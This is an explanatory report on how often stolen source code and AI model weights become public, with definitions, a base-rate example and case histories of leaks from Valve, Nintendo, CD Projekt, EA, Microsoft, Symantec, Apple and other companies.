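# How often stolen source code and AI models become public

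## What counts as a theft, a leak and a publication

Companies that make software and artificial intelligence (AI) models usually sell the use of their products and keep the underlying files secret. Thieves sometimes take those files, which may then become public or stay in private use. In 2003 a German hacker, Axel Gembe, broke into the network of the American game studio Valve and took the code of its unfinished game Half-Life 2. The code was soon on file-sharing networks, where anyone could download it. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel had an insider copy the control software of its American supplier AMSC, and ran it in its own turbines. Prosecutors did not describe Sinovel publishing any of the code.

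Sinovel's theft still did enormous damage to AMSC. The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, and the company shed almost 700 jobs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. How badly a theft hurts its victim is therefore a separate question from whether the stolen material becomes public, which depends on whether the copy stays with one rival or is available to anyone with an internet connection. Counting such cases requires careful definitions, because small changes in what counts as a theft or a publication change the totals.

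### Source code and model weights

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines source code as the human-readable instructions that determine how a piece of software operates. A compiler usually translates what programmers write into a form that a machine can run but a person can barely follow, and customers get only the compiled version. Sinovel's insider, who ran the automation department of an AMSC subsidiary in Austria, downloaded the source code. Sinovel then had it compiled and copied only the compiled version into several turbines in Massachusetts, so inspecting those turbines would not have revealed the source code.

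A rival who has a product's source code can see how the product works, alter it and build a new version, and an attacker can search the code for weaknesses. Building a working product may require more than the source code. Gembe also took game assets and other files, and Kotaku reported that these were enough for people to build a working but unfinished Half-Life 2.

A current AI model is a network of simple connected units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are good, and the final values are numbers called weights. The weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, whereas Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most chatbot users never handle the weights, because they send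 text to the developer's computers and get text back.

An AI company's source code and model weights can become public separately. In March 2026, the AI developer Anthropic accidentally made public around 500,000 lines of source code from its programming tool Claude Code. The code was part of the harness, the software around a model that instructs it how to use other tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the weights of the Claude model itself stayed private.

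Model weights ought to be easier to protect than source code. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while researchers' code is on many hard drives and in shared documents, and much of the know-how is in people's heads. Someone can also learn a good deal from a fragment of source code, whereas a fragment of a weights file is usually of little use.

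The count excludes know-how that someone picks up from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, because there is no file to publish. It also excludes distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. The new model may be similar to the existing one, but the developer has not taken the weights.

### Why nobody can take a copy back

Once a file is published, its owner can't recall it and can only try to make copies harder to find. Bengio and colleagues write that hosting sites can delete a model's weights, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can still get them from anyone who stored or reposted them. The developer also can't repair copies that others hold, whereas a company that runs a model on its own machines can fix a fault for every user at once. Users can also remove a published model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it,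 which means training it a little further on examples of their own choosing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also stresses this risk.

Source code behaves in much the same way. Within hours of the discovery of the Claude Code files, people had archived the complete set in several places on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic answered with a copyright request. One programmer had by then used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, which kept it available, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. (The number in that headline is too high as a measure of the spread, because the request also caught legitimate copies.)

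"Never published" always means "not published so far", because stolen material that is private today may become public later. Once public, it does not become private again.

### Taking and publishing

A thief who copies a file leaves the original with its owner, and courts have had trouble deciding whether this is theft. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs, uploaded the source code of its high-speed trading system to a server in Germany. A US federal appeals court held that the National Stolen Property Act did not apply, partly because Goldman could still use its code. New York's highest court later upheld a conviction under a state law. Fahey wrote for that court in *The People v. Sergey Aleynikov* that code begins as something intangible but the medium holding it is generally physical. The court added that a person can intend to appropriate source code without intending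 to deprive the owner of it (reprinted in New York Appellate Digest, 2018).

Federal trade secret law is better suited to copying. The economic espionage offence, as published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, covers unauthorised copying and downloading as well as stealing. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a person can misappropriate a trade secret either by acquiring it through improper means or by disclosing or using it without consent.

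In this report, a theft means taking secret material without permission, whatever the thief does with it later. The Sinovel and Gembe cases both count, and so would a case where an intruder copied a model and then did nothing with it.

Material is published once anyone who looks for it can download it, even if nobody has noticed it yet. Someone put the source code of Presto, the engine of an older version of the Opera web browser, on GitHub in February 2016, and it went unnoticed until January 2017. Its publication date is February 2016. The contents of an encrypted archive are not public as long as no outsider can open it, however many people have downloaded it. A sale to one buyer or a swap within a closed group is also private.

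Developers also publish model weights on purpose, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. This is called an open-weight release. A leak is publication without the owner's consent.

### Three routes to the public

A leak can begin with a theft. An outsider breaks in or an employee takes files, and the thief or someone who later obtains the files posts them.

A leak can also begin with someone who received the model legitimately. Under gated access, a developer may give a model to chosen recipients, such as university researchers, on condition that they don't pass it on. A recipient who posts the files has broken that condition but hasn't stolen anything. According to the catalogue entry PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak*, as more people get access, the risk of a leak can grow and the person responsible becomes harder to identify. Ordinary customers who use a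 model through the developer's website never receive the weights, so they can't leak them this way.

An employee who steals a copy can be hard to distinguish from a recipient who breaks a promise. The test is whether the owner agreed to let that person keep a copy. AMSC let its engineer work with the software but never agreed to a copy going to Sinovel, so the engineer's act was a theft.

Source code can leak by accident, without a thief or a disloyal recipient. Around 1996 the game company Electronic Arts mistakenly put the source code of its football game FIFA 97 on a demonstration disc. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it uploaded Claude Code to npm, a public library that developers use to distribute software. The upload included a source map, a file that links the finished program back to its original text. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it on 31 March 2026. Anthropic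 called the episode human error in packaging, "not a security breach", and this report likewise classifies it as a leak rather than a theft. Nolan reports that an early version of the same tool had also exposed its code in February 2025.

The totals depend on how one sorts such cases. In 2022, thieves took image models from the AI company NovelAI, and the files became public. Yet Bengio and colleagues, who mention theft and leakage as separate ways for closed weights to get out, wrote that there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft as of December 2025. Someone who counts only the largest general-purpose models, or who requires stricter confirmation, might exclude NovelAI, but the case is a theft under the definition given above.

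### Four outcomes of a theft

Every theft ends, so far as anyone knows, in one of four ways.

*Published in full* means that anyone can download everything of substance the thief took. A thief who steals one of a victim's fifty secret programs and posts all of it has published in full, even though the other forty-nine remain secret.

*Published in part* means the thief posted only some of what they took, perhaps as a sample to frighten the victim into paying. It is often hard to tell from full publication, because the only figure for how much was taken may be the thief's own claim, which could be exaggerated. Both count as publication when calculating a rate, but they are worth recording separately because the thief may have held back the most important part. For example, an intruder at an AI company could post the source code and keep the weights.

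*Used or sold privately* covers cases like Sinovel's, in which the material is used or sold but stays within a closed group. If a buyer later posts what a thief sold, the case counts as a publication, because each case is recorded under the most public outcome it has reached.

*No known use* is the least informative of the four labels. It covers thieves who did nothing with what they took, those the police caught before they could use it, and those who used it in secret. If a spy agency read stolen code to find flaws in the product, for example, the theft would get this label. The label describes only what is publicly known, so it is weak evidence that the stolen material went unused.

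### The publication share and the yearly chance of a leak

The publication share is the fraction of thefts whose material is later published. Readers can easily confuse it with the chance that a given secret leaks in a given year, which can be very different.

Suppose that there are 1,000 secrets, that thieves steal 50 of them in a year, and that 10 of those 50 end up public. The publication share is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The chance that any one secret leaks through theft that year is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The two are linked by a multiplication:

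yearly chance of a leak through theft = yearly chance of theft × publication share

Here that is 5% × 20% = 1%. Either factor can change while the other stays the same, as the other rows of this invented example show.

| Case | Stolen, of 1,000 | Published | Publication share | Yearly chance of a leak through theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 10 | 20% | 1% |
| Better security halves the thefts | 25 | 5 | 20% | 0.5% |
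| Thieves turn to posting most of what they take | 50 | 40 | 80% | 4% |

Even in the last row, where four in five thefts become public, a given secret has a 96% chance of not becoming public that year. Over ten years, a 1% yearly chance of becoming public grows to a little under 10%, and a 4% yearly chance to about a third, if the yearly chance stays the same and each year is independent of the others.

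Suppose the starting case also includes five leaks by people with gated access and five accidental exposures. The yearly chance of a leak by any route correctly doubles to 2%, since 20 secrets in 1,000 are now public. Pooling all the incidents would give 20 public out of 60, or a third, but that fraction is not the publication share. An accidental exposure is public from the start, so it provides no evidence about what thieves do with what they steal.

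Past cases are better evidence for the share of thefts that end in publication than for the yearly chance of a leak. Researchers can list known thefts and follow what happened to them, but nobody has a list of all the secret programs and models in the world, so there is no real count to replace the 1,000 in the example. Hidden thefts can still make the measured share wrong. If thieves had quietly taken another 50 secrets and published none, the true share would be 10% instead of 20%, although the yearly chance of a leak would still be 1%.

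A share calculated this way is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across a class of cases, before considering the details of any one case. The rate depends on which class is chosen, known as the reference class. A rate taken from stolen games may be a poor guide to stolen industrial code, because far more people want to see an unfinished game than the software that steadies a wind turbine's output. It is an open question whether stolen AI models are more like the games or the industrial code.

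The distinction between theft and publication matters to the argument that developers may as well release an AI model's weights, since the weights will be stolen or leaked anyway and secrecy gains little. Theft supports this argument only if thieves often succeed and the stolen weights then reach the public. If most thieves keep the weights to themselves, secrecy still withholds the model from everyone except the thieves and their customers.

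## Video game source code from Half-Life 2 to Pokémon

Stolen game code has often ended up on public download sites, though in a few cases it went to a single buyer or disappeared. For the theft from Valve, both the intruder's route and the dates are unusually well documented.

### Half-Life 2

Axel Gembe's favourite game was the first Half-Life, and in 2002 he had the idea of breaking into Valve's network to find out about the sequel. *Half-Life 2 leak*, an article in the fan-written encyclopedia Combine OverWiki, describes how he did it. Valve's name server, the machine that matches web addresses to computers, would send its full list to anyone who requested it, so Gembe soon had the names of all the company's subdomains. He then noticed that Valve's address range included a server belonging to Tangis, a firm managed by the brother of Valve's head, Gabe Newell. Valve had no firewall between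 that server and its internal network. Once inside, Gembe found an account called "build" with a blank password on the machine that controlled logins. He cracked the other passwords and could then open whatever he liked.

At first the intruder read design documents. Nobody at Valve noticed him for weeks, so he searched further, found the game's source code and downloaded it on 19 September 2003. He took only the main development branch because Valve had too many side branches for him to check. He had to change some of the code before the game would run on his computer.

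Newell gave the same date in a public statement that October, which Gibson reprinted in *Half-Life 2 Source Leak*: "Around 9/19 someone made a copy of the HL-2 source tree." But Newell described the break-in differently. He said someone had been reading his email since about 11 September, and that Valve had found keystroke recorders on several of its machines. He suspected that they had been installed through a flaw in the email program Outlook, though he called this speculation. Both accounts can be true, since an intruder who came in through the Tangis server could have installed the recorders afterwards.

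The source code was on the internet by 2 October, 13 days after Gembe copied it, and an unfinished version of the game followed on 7 October. The Register's *Half Life hacker refused FBI sting bait* (2008) says the code first circulated in September, but Willison wrote in a blog post on 3 October 2003, *Outlook not so good*, that about 100 MB had leaked the day before.

Gembe probably did not publish the Half-Life 2 code himself. In February 2004, a hacker emailed Valve with credible technical details, claiming responsibility for the break-in but not the leak. Combine OverWiki attributes the leak to a friend of Gembe's, which would mean that Gembe lost control of the code by sharing it with one person.

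Valve kept writing to the hacker at the FBI's request. He confirmed in a phone interview that he was Gembe, and Valve then invited him to a fake job interview in the United States, where the FBI could have arrested him. Gembe stayed in Germany. The Register reports that prosecutors there charged him with the Valve hack and that he received probation, but according to Combine OverWiki, the charges were unrelated to the leak. The accounts may differ because the German case concerned the break-in and did not settle who put the code online.

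Valve announced on 23 September that Half-Life 2 would miss its release date, more than a week before the code became public, so the dates do not support fans' frequent claim that the leak made the game late. The leak showed how far the game was from being finished, as Inverse points out, and seems to have caused some further delay. Newell told GameSpot, "We lost a fair amount of time because of the theft." Half-Life 2 went on sale in November 2004.

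### More Valve code, with no known thief

Other Valve code has come out since, and much of it is hard to classify. In 2012, a 2007 version of Valve's game engine code appeared on a Russian underground forum. Gameranx repeated a story that a hacker called Adamix had taken the code in an earlier breach and tried to sell it while keeping it exclusive, and that another hacker then stole it from Adamix.

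In April 2020, code for Counter-Strike: Global Offensive and Team Fortress 2 spread online. Valve said it came from files given to partners in 2017, which would make it a leak from gated access rather than a theft. In January 2023, someone released many of Valve's internal development files at once, after small pieces had been getting out for years.

The largest releases came in 2026. On 29 August someone posted about 13 terabytes of files from an old server of Steam, Valve's online game shop. The code of F-Stop, a cancelled project, followed in September. Code for Half-Life 2: Episode Three, a sequel that Valve never released, came out in November. GamesRadar+'s *Half-Life 2 Episode 3 source code leak reveals more of Valve's apparent plans* dates that code to around 2008. *Portal 2's Full Source Code Has Leaked, and Half-Life 2* (Fowler, 2026) reports that what looks like the full source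 code of Portal 2 surfaced on 30 November. *Potężny wyciek z Valve. Wśród znalezisk wyczekiwany Half-Life* (Petryszyn, 2026) adds that it was first shared on a Discord chat server and soon reached the open internet. Someone compiled it, which is a good sign that it is genuine.

Nobody has established who took the 2026 material, or when. A thief could have had the code from 2008 for 18 years, or it could have stayed on a former partner's hard drive until last month, so we can't use these releases to estimate how long stolen code stays private.

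### Nintendo's files, 2018 to 2021

Zammis Clark, a British security researcher, was on bail for breaking into Microsoft when he broke into Nintendo. Warren, in *Security researcher pleads guilty to hacking into Microsoft and Nintendo*, reported the details from the London court. Clark got into Nintendo's network in March 2018 and reached servers that held code for unreleased games. He stole 2,365 usernames and passwords before Nintendo discovered him in May. Nintendo estimated its losses at between £700,000 and £1.4 million. Clark pleaded guilty in 2019 and got 15 months, suspended for 18 months. (GamesIndustry.biz's *Hacker sentenced to 18 months imprisonment for accessing Microsoft, Nintendo servers* mixes up the two numbers in its headline but has them right in the text.)

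The court case therefore establishes the break-in and the stolen logins. The evidence about the game files is weaker and comes mainly from a person called Ganix, who released early Pokémon artwork in December 2019 and gave an interview a few days later. According to VGDensetsu's *Gigaleak, preservation, emulation and content distribution*, Ganix said that all the leaked Pokémon material came from a March 2018 hack by someone called Wack0. A 2015 letter from a software company to Clark shows that Wack0 was Clark. VGDensetsu adds that Clark had shared the files with Ganix in confidence, and that Ganix released some of them without permission.

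Clark had done something similar before, when he got into Microsoft's servers and shared his access in a chat room. Hackers from several countries then used that access.

Publication was slow and piecemeal. A 1997 demonstration version of Pokémon Gold and Silver came out at the end of May 2018, the same month that Nintendo discovered the intrusion. MarioCube Wiki's *Zammis Clark Breach*, another fan-written source, lists what happened next:

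- In February 2019 a fan group called Helix Chamber released early Pokémon artwork that it had received from Ganix.
- In June 2019 Ganix gave a test version of Pokémon Diamond to a group that studies unused game content. Ganix claimed to have copied it from a cartridge and supplied a photograph. People later concluded that Ganix had probably compiled it from the stolen source code.
- In December 2019 Ganix uploaded the artwork from Diamond and Pearl, and a friend passed the address to 4chan, an anonymous message board.

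Pokémon source code and development tools leaked in spring 2020, followed by technical documents for several Nintendo consoles. The release that fans named the Gigaleak came on 24 July, with material from the Mario, Zelda and Star Fox series. More batches appeared until July 2021.

Clark is the likely source, and Ganix held at least the Pokémon files in 2019. Nobody has identified the person who started the Gigaleak. The title of the 4chan thread insulted Ganix, which suggests a quarrel among people who had already been trading the files. Some files may also have come from outside Nintendo's network. VGDensetsu suspects they came from the servers of BroadOn, a contractor that had developed software for the Wii.

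Nintendo did not comment officially on the Gigaleak for nearly two years, according to GamesRadar+. But Dylan Cuthbert, who had worked on Star Fox 2, recognised one of the leaked tools, and the volume of consistent detail makes a hoax very unlikely. By early May 2020, about three gigabytes of a reported two terabytes were public. Later batches added to that, but how much remains private is unknown.

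The excitement may also have led someone to release older stolen code. On 30 July 2020, someone posted the source code of Epic Games' Unreal Championship 2. Hackers had broken into Epic in 2011, and VGDensetsu suggests that one of them may have kept the code for nine years, though nobody has shown this.

### Cyberpunk 2077, FIFA 21 and Insomniac

In February 2021 the Polish studio CD Projekt announced that intruders had copied its data and left a ransom note. The intruders claimed in the note to have the source code of Cyberpunk 2077 and The Witcher 3, and threatened to sell or publish it. CD Projekt refused to negotiate and published the note.

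Within days, a seller put the code up for auction on a hacking forum, starting at $1 million. The seller soon closed the auction, saying that someone outside the forum had made a good offer on condition that the code not be distributed further. No buyer has ever come forward, and the seller would have had reason to claim an offer even without one.

Encrypted copies of the data were already online by then, but outsiders could not open them. On 6 June 2021 someone posted the Cyberpunk 2077 code in an archive of about 96 gigabytes that anyone could open. CD Projekt acknowledged a few days later that data from the attack was circulating. If there was a buyer, the promised exclusivity lasted less than four months.

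Electronic Arts (EA) confirmed in June 2021 that intruders had taken source code and development tools. The thieves claimed to have 780 gigabytes, including the code of the football game FIFA 21 and of Frostbite, the engine behind many EA games. They asked $28 million for it but found no buyer. They then tried to extort EA, posting a small sample in mid-July. EA did not pay, and by the end of the month the thieves had released the rest.

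The sale failed because the code was hard to profit from. Criminals can quickly turn stolen card numbers into money, but they have little use for the code of a football game. A rival studio could learn from it but would risk a lawsuit. Once EA had also refused to pay, the thieves had nothing to gain by keeping the code secret.

Insomniac Games, the American studio behind several Spider-Man games, suffered a ransomware attack in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. In such attacks, criminals lock or copy a victim's files and demand payment. A gang called Rhysida demanded about $2 million and gave Insomniac a week to pay. In December it published more than 1.3 million files and implied that it had sold the small remainder. The files included source code, staff documents, plans for future games and an early version of an unreleased game about the superhero Wolverine.

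### Game Freak and Arc System Works

Hackers stole files from Game Freak, which develops the main Pokémon games, in a separate break-in in August 2024. *Game Freak data leak*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), puts the total at 1.8 terabytes. Game Freak confirmed the break-in that October but spoke only about the personal data of about 2,600 current and former staff. It did not comment on whether unreleased games had leaked, according to The Record's *Pokémon video game developer confirms its systems were breached by hackers*. By then, Pokémon source code and design documents were already spreading online.

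The material came from a Discord user called GameFreakOUT, who posted for about a month and then said they were withdrawing for safety reasons, according to The A.V. Club's *Massive Pokémon Leaks Details Future Games, Budgets, And More*. In April 2025, Nintendo asked a California court to make Discord identify the user. Insider Gaming's *Nintendo Lawyers Are Asking a US Court to Force Discord to Reveal* reports that Nintendo wanted the user's name, address, phone number and email address.

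In October 2025, GameFreakOUT apparently returned and posted the source code of Pokémon Legends: Z-A, which went on sale that month. Nintendo Life (2025) reported that the leak also included five test versions and about 10 gigabytes of documents. If all of this came from the August 2024 break-in, the hacker had published only part of the stolen material in October 2024 and had kept the code of an unreleased game private for 14 months.

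The theft from Arc System Works, the Japanese studio behind the fighting game Guilty Gear Strive, became public in May 2025. Kelly (2025) reported the leak on 10 May in *Guilty Gear Strive Entire Source Code Leaked*, and the company issued a statement on 14 May, according to Essential Japan's *“Guilty Gear” developer Arc System Works reports cyberattack and data leak*. The date of the break-in is not public. Kelly thought it looked like an inside job, but the company blamed a third party who had accessed its systems illegally, as V writes in *Guilty Gear Strive developer acknowledges data leak, says player information is unaffected*.

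The hacker put almost a terabyte of files on a public Discord server, said getting in had been "easy" and disappeared, according to Dexerto's *Guilty Gear Strive source code leak explained*. There is no sign of a ransom demand or attempted sale.

### Code that stayed private

In 2003, the year of the Half-Life 2 leak, a Chinese hacker obtained the source code of Lineage II, an online role-playing game from the South Korean company NCSoft. The hacker sold it to a man in California, who used it to run a bootleg version of the game. NCSoft warned him that this was illegal, but he continued for years. In 2007, the FBI raided his home, seized his servers and shut down his website.

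This buyer had good reason to keep the code to himself, because anyone else who had it could have opened competing servers. People came to his servers because they couldn't easily play elsewhere without paying NCSoft. Keeping stolen code private while using it is easier with an online game than with a game like Half-Life 2, because the operator can let thousands of people play without giving any of them the server's code.

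League of Legends is a less certain case because no public copy of its stolen source code has been confirmed. The game's developer, Riot Games, said in January 2023 that attackers had tricked their way into its systems and taken the source code for the game, its sister title Teamfight Tactics and an old anti-cheat program. Riot received a ransom demand and refused to pay. A seller then offered the code at auction, starting at $1 million, but no sale has been confirmed.

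Riot warned that the theft could lead to new cheating software. A maker of such software would be a plausible buyer and would want to keep the code private, because if its material became public, Riot could study it and other cheat-makers could copy its tricks. But the thieves may equally have found no buyer and given up, so the case counts as "no known use".

People who steal source code out of curiosity may also keep it private. Between 2011 and 2013, a group called Xbox Underground repeatedly broke into Microsoft's network and copied source code, technical specifications and logins. It also got into Valve, Epic and other game companies. Members said they were curious about Microsoft's unreleased Xbox One console. The group used stolen credentials to enter a Microsoft building and carry out prototypes. The case is well known because of a 65-page indictment. Without the prosecution, outsiders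 might have heard little about the copied code.

Some claimed thefts may never have happened. A group called Crimson Collective claimed to have hacked Nintendo and offered a screenshot of folders as evidence, but Tom's Hardware treated the attack as unconfirmed. Such a claim does not belong in a count of thefts until there is better evidence.

| Material | Taken | Published | Who took it | Outcome |
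|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage II | 2003 | No known publication | A hacker in China | Sold and used privately |
| Half-Life 2 | 19 September 2003 | 2 October 2003 | Axel Gembe | Published, probably by a friend |
| Nintendo consoles and games | March to May 2018 | May 2018 to July 2021, mostly 2020 | Probably Zammis Clark | Published in part |
| Cyberpunk 2077 | By February 2021 | June 2021 | Unidentified extortionists | Published after a claimed sale |
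| FIFA 21 | By June 2021 | July 2021 | Unidentified extortionists | Published after a failed sale |
| League of Legends | January 2023 | No confirmed public copy | Unidentified extortionists | No known use; offered at auction |
| Insomniac Games | By December 2023 | December 2023 | Rhysida | Published in part |
| Game Freak's Pokémon games | August 2024 | October 2024 and October 2025 | Discord user GameFreakOUT, apparently | Published, at first in part |
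| Guilty Gear Strive | Unknown | By 10 May 2025 | Unidentified | Published |

The 2022 theft from the makers of Grand Theft Auto belongs with the Lapsus$ group's other crimes and is not in the table.

### Why thieves and their friends publish games

Millions of people have played Pokémon or Half-Life, and some of them badly want to see what the developers left out. Many leaked builds can also run on an ordinary home computer, so these fans can play them immediately.

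This interest is older than most of the cases above. In 1992, a development version of Sega's Sonic the Hedgehog 2 leaked a few months before the game went on sale. One of its makers, Yuji Naka, said somebody had stolen a cartridge at a trade show in New York, while a colleague said hackers had taken it. Unlicensed manufacturers sold copies, and in 1999 a fan found the program on a Chinese website. Fans have since built websites about development versions and cut levels.

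Collectors have mixed incentives. VGDensetsu writes that development versions that might have sold for a hundred dollars in the early 2000s now sell for more than a thousand, which gives owners a reason to keep their copies scarce. But anyone who wants to impress other collectors has to show them something, and each person who receives a copy can pass it on. Ganix's story about a cartridge looks like an attempt to take credit for a find while hiding where it came from.

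Other people publish on principle. Some fans believe that every game and development version should be available to all, because companies look after their own history so badly. Square Enix, for example, lost the source code of the PlayStation version of Final Fantasy VIII, and two Namco employees had to persuade their company not to throw away 350 boxes of documents. In 2000 the code of the flight simulator Falcon 4.0 became public, apparently leaked on purpose so that players could keep the game alive.

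An archive can preserve a file without putting it on the internet, as the Game Preservation Society in Japan does. The Nintendo releases also included private conversations between employees, which preservation did not require. Some concerned sexual harassment, and the victims had no say in whether strangers read about it.

It is hard to say which motive matters most, because most of the people who posted these files have never been identified, and those who have spoken had reasons to make themselves look good. Stolen files can become public even when the thief doesn't want them to. Gembe and Clark both seem to have shared files with someone they trusted, and that person, or someone who later received the files, made them public.

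### What people did with the code

People who got the leaked code mostly played with it. One reader commenting on Kotaku Australia's *That Time A German Hacker Leaked Half-Life 2’s Source Code* remembers playing the stolen version at a gaming party while a crowd watched. Fans have since made the cancelled F-Stop fully playable, and the Episode Three code may help them build their own version of the unreleased sequel.

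Fans had argued for years about whether Luigi was hidden in Super Mario 64, and the leaked Nintendo files contained an official model of him that the developers had not used. Others used source code to track down the original sound samples behind the music of Super Mario World. The files also included the software for the WorkBoy, a cancelled accessory that would have turned the Game Boy into a pocket organiser, and someone used it to get a surviving prototype working.

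Commercial use seems to have been rare, apart from the bootleg Lineage II servers. Leaked console code could help programmers write better emulators, which run console games on a computer. But the developers of Dolphin, an emulator for Nintendo's GameCube and Wii, said that using any of it would end their project. They had a public name and a product to lose, and Nintendo is quick to sue, while an anonymous fan who restores a lost level has much less to fear.

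The leaks also created risks for players. When the Half-Life 2 code leaked, Willison wrote that the biggest worry was cheating, since the code would help people find ways to manipulate the game. Arc System Works warned its customers not to download the Guilty Gear files because they might contain malware.

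## Source code of operating systems, network equipment and online services

When an operating system's source code leaks, people usually worry that attackers will find mistakes in it and use them against everyone who runs the product. Many people had this worry in February 2004, when parts of the source code of Microsoft's Windows appeared on the internet.

### Three Windows leaks

Microsoft (2004) learned on 12 February that portions of the source code for Windows 2000 and the older Windows NT 4.0 were online, and later said that nobody had broken into its network to get them. Within a day, a mailing-list post by bladi (2004), *Windows2000 who relase the code?*, provided a better lead on the source of the leak. The leaked files included a core dump, a copy of a program's memory that the Linux operating system saves when the program crashes, which contained an email address at a company called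 Mainsoft. Mainsoft had licensed Windows source code from Microsoft since 1994 and used it to make Windows programs run on Unix computers.

The archive held 30,915 files dated July 2000, according to eWeek, so the code was about three and a half years old when it leaked. It was a small part of Windows and included Internet Explorer 5, but Directions on Microsoft (2004) reported that it was too little to build a running copy of the system. Nobody has publicly established how the code left Mainsoft. The case is a theft if an intruder took it, or a leak from gated access if a Mainsoft employee posted it. The best-known conviction was of William Genovese, an American who had only offered the leaked code for sale on his website.

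Gallagher (2004), in *MS Duck and Cover*, warned that the leak considerably raised the threat to companies running Windows. Within days, someone published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5 that they had apparently found by reading the code. Microsoft replied that it had already fixed the problem in a newer version. The feared wave of attacks did not follow. The worst Windows worm of that spring, Sasser, relied on a different flaw, which the security company eEye had reported to Microsoft in October 2003, four months before the leak.

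The 2017 leak of Windows 10 source code was smaller than the first reports suggested. Microsoft confirmed only that a portion of the code was online. This was the Shared Source Kit, which covers the parts of Windows that deal with USB devices, storage and Wi-Fi. Alex Ionescu, an expert on Windows internals, said that no other source code had leaked, according to SecurityWeek. *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked* (Morris, 2017) relayed a claim by The Register that "a massive trove" had come out, including unreleased versions of Windows. Those versions were on BetaArchive, a hobbyist site whose members had added them over a long period.

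OSnews pointed out that Microsoft routinely gives this kind of code to hardware makers, universities and some large customers. Someone allowed to have the kit therefore probably passed it on, which would make this a leak from gated access.

The most complete of the three leaks came in September 2020, when an anonymous user posted the source code of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 on 4chan. According to Security Affairs, a developer known as NTDEV compiled Server 2003 without trouble, but the XP code lacked some critical files, including the program that handles logins. By then XP was 19 years old, and Microsoft had ended regular support for both systems.

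*Source Code of Windows XP, Server 2003 leaked* (Paganini, 2020) reports that the person who posted the files claimed to have collected them over a few months and said that Microsoft code had circulated among hackers for years. If so, a closed group kept the code private for a long time before one member, or someone they trusted, made it public. The claim is unverified, but the Nintendo files seem to have become public in a similar way.

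Nobody has publicly traced a major outbreak to any of these leaks. That is only moderate evidence that the leaks did little harm, because newer versions of Windows inherit some old code, and an attacker who finds a flaw by reading leaked code has no reason to explain how they found it.

### pcAnywhere and iBoot

Symantec, an American security software company, took about six years to confirm the theft of its source code. In January 2012 a hacker called YamaTough claimed to have the source code of Norton Antivirus. Symantec at first acknowledged losing code for only two business products. About two weeks later, according to SecurityWeek, it said that a theft in 2006 had exposed code for several Norton products and pcAnywhere, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Rashid (2012) reported in *Symantec Confirms Source Code Stolen in 2006 Breach It Didn’t Know About* that the company had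 not known about the theft until then.

The stolen code was old, but current versions of pcAnywhere still contained much of it. An attacker who understood the code might have been able to intercept a session between two computers. *Symantec Warns pcAnywhere Users to Disable Tool Due to Source Code Theft* (Rashid, 2012) reports that Symantec acknowledged this risk a week after reassuring its customers. Symantec advised all users to disable the program until the company had finished repairs, and Boston University's *Security Issue with pcAnywhere* announced that the university would block the program's incoming connections.

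YamaTough then negotiated by email over a $50,000 payment with someone who claimed to work for Symantec but was working with the police. The talks failed, and in February the hackers posted the pcAnywhere code. Symantec confirmed to SecurityWeek that it was genuine. Nobody has established who took the code in 2006 or what they did with it over the next six years. If YamaTough's group had kept quiet, Symantec's customers might never have heard of the theft.

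In 2016 an Apple employee copied the source code of iBoot, the program that checks an iPhone's operating system as it starts. The employee leaked it to help friends in the jailbreaking community, whose members remove Apple's restrictions on what an iPhone can run. According to MacRumors' *iPhone Source Code Was Leaked by Low-Level Apple Employee* (2018), five people received the iBoot code and other Apple code. The other code had not spread widely when the article was published.

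The five shared the code with others, who shared it further. According to Gizmodo, it eventually appeared on Reddit, and in February 2018 somebody outside the original group put it on GitHub. In a Motherboard article preserved by the Interesting People mailing list, the iPhone researcher Jonathan Levin called it the "biggest leak" in the phone's history.

Apple had GitHub remove the code. It also said that the security of its products did not depend on keeping source code secret, according to iClarified's *Apple Confirms iBoot Source Code Leak is Real, Downplays Significance* (2018). The employee's copying was theft, even if Apple had let them work with the code. As with Half-Life 2, the person who took the code lost control of it by sharing it with friends.

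### Cisco, Twitch, Yandex and Opera

In May 2004, an intruder copied source code from Cisco, whose routers direct much of the world's internet traffic. The intruder claimed to have about 800 megabytes, and a small sample appeared on a Russian website. The rest does not seem to have become public. The intruder made no known ransom demand, and the most likely motive is showing off. US prosecutors later charged Philip Gabriel Pettersson, a Swede who was 16 at the time of the theft, and handed the case to Sweden.

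In October 2021, an anonymous user posted about 125 gigabytes of data from the video-streaming site Twitch on 4chan, including source code and records of what Twitch had paid its streamers. To explain the leak, the user called Twitch's community toxic and said that releasing the files would encourage competition. Twitch said that a server configuration mistake had let an outsider in. The user labelled the release "part one", but no second part is known to have come out.

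About 44 gigabytes of code from Yandex, the Russian search company, appeared on a hacking forum in January 2023. The files dated from February 2022, the month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Yandex denied that outsiders had hacked it. Grigory Bakunov, a former senior manager there, said an employee had leaked the code for political reasons and had not tried to sell it to competitors. Marketers soon began studying the code for clues about how Yandex ranks web pages.

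Opera's Presto engine had little commercial value by the time it leaked, because Opera had switched its main browser to a different engine in 2013. The uploader's motive is unknown. The code went unnoticed for about eleven months on GitHub, a site used by millions of programmers. A company's statement that it has seen no public copy of its stolen code is therefore good evidence that the code isn't circulating widely, but doesn't rule out an obscure copy.

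### Google, Microsoft and F5

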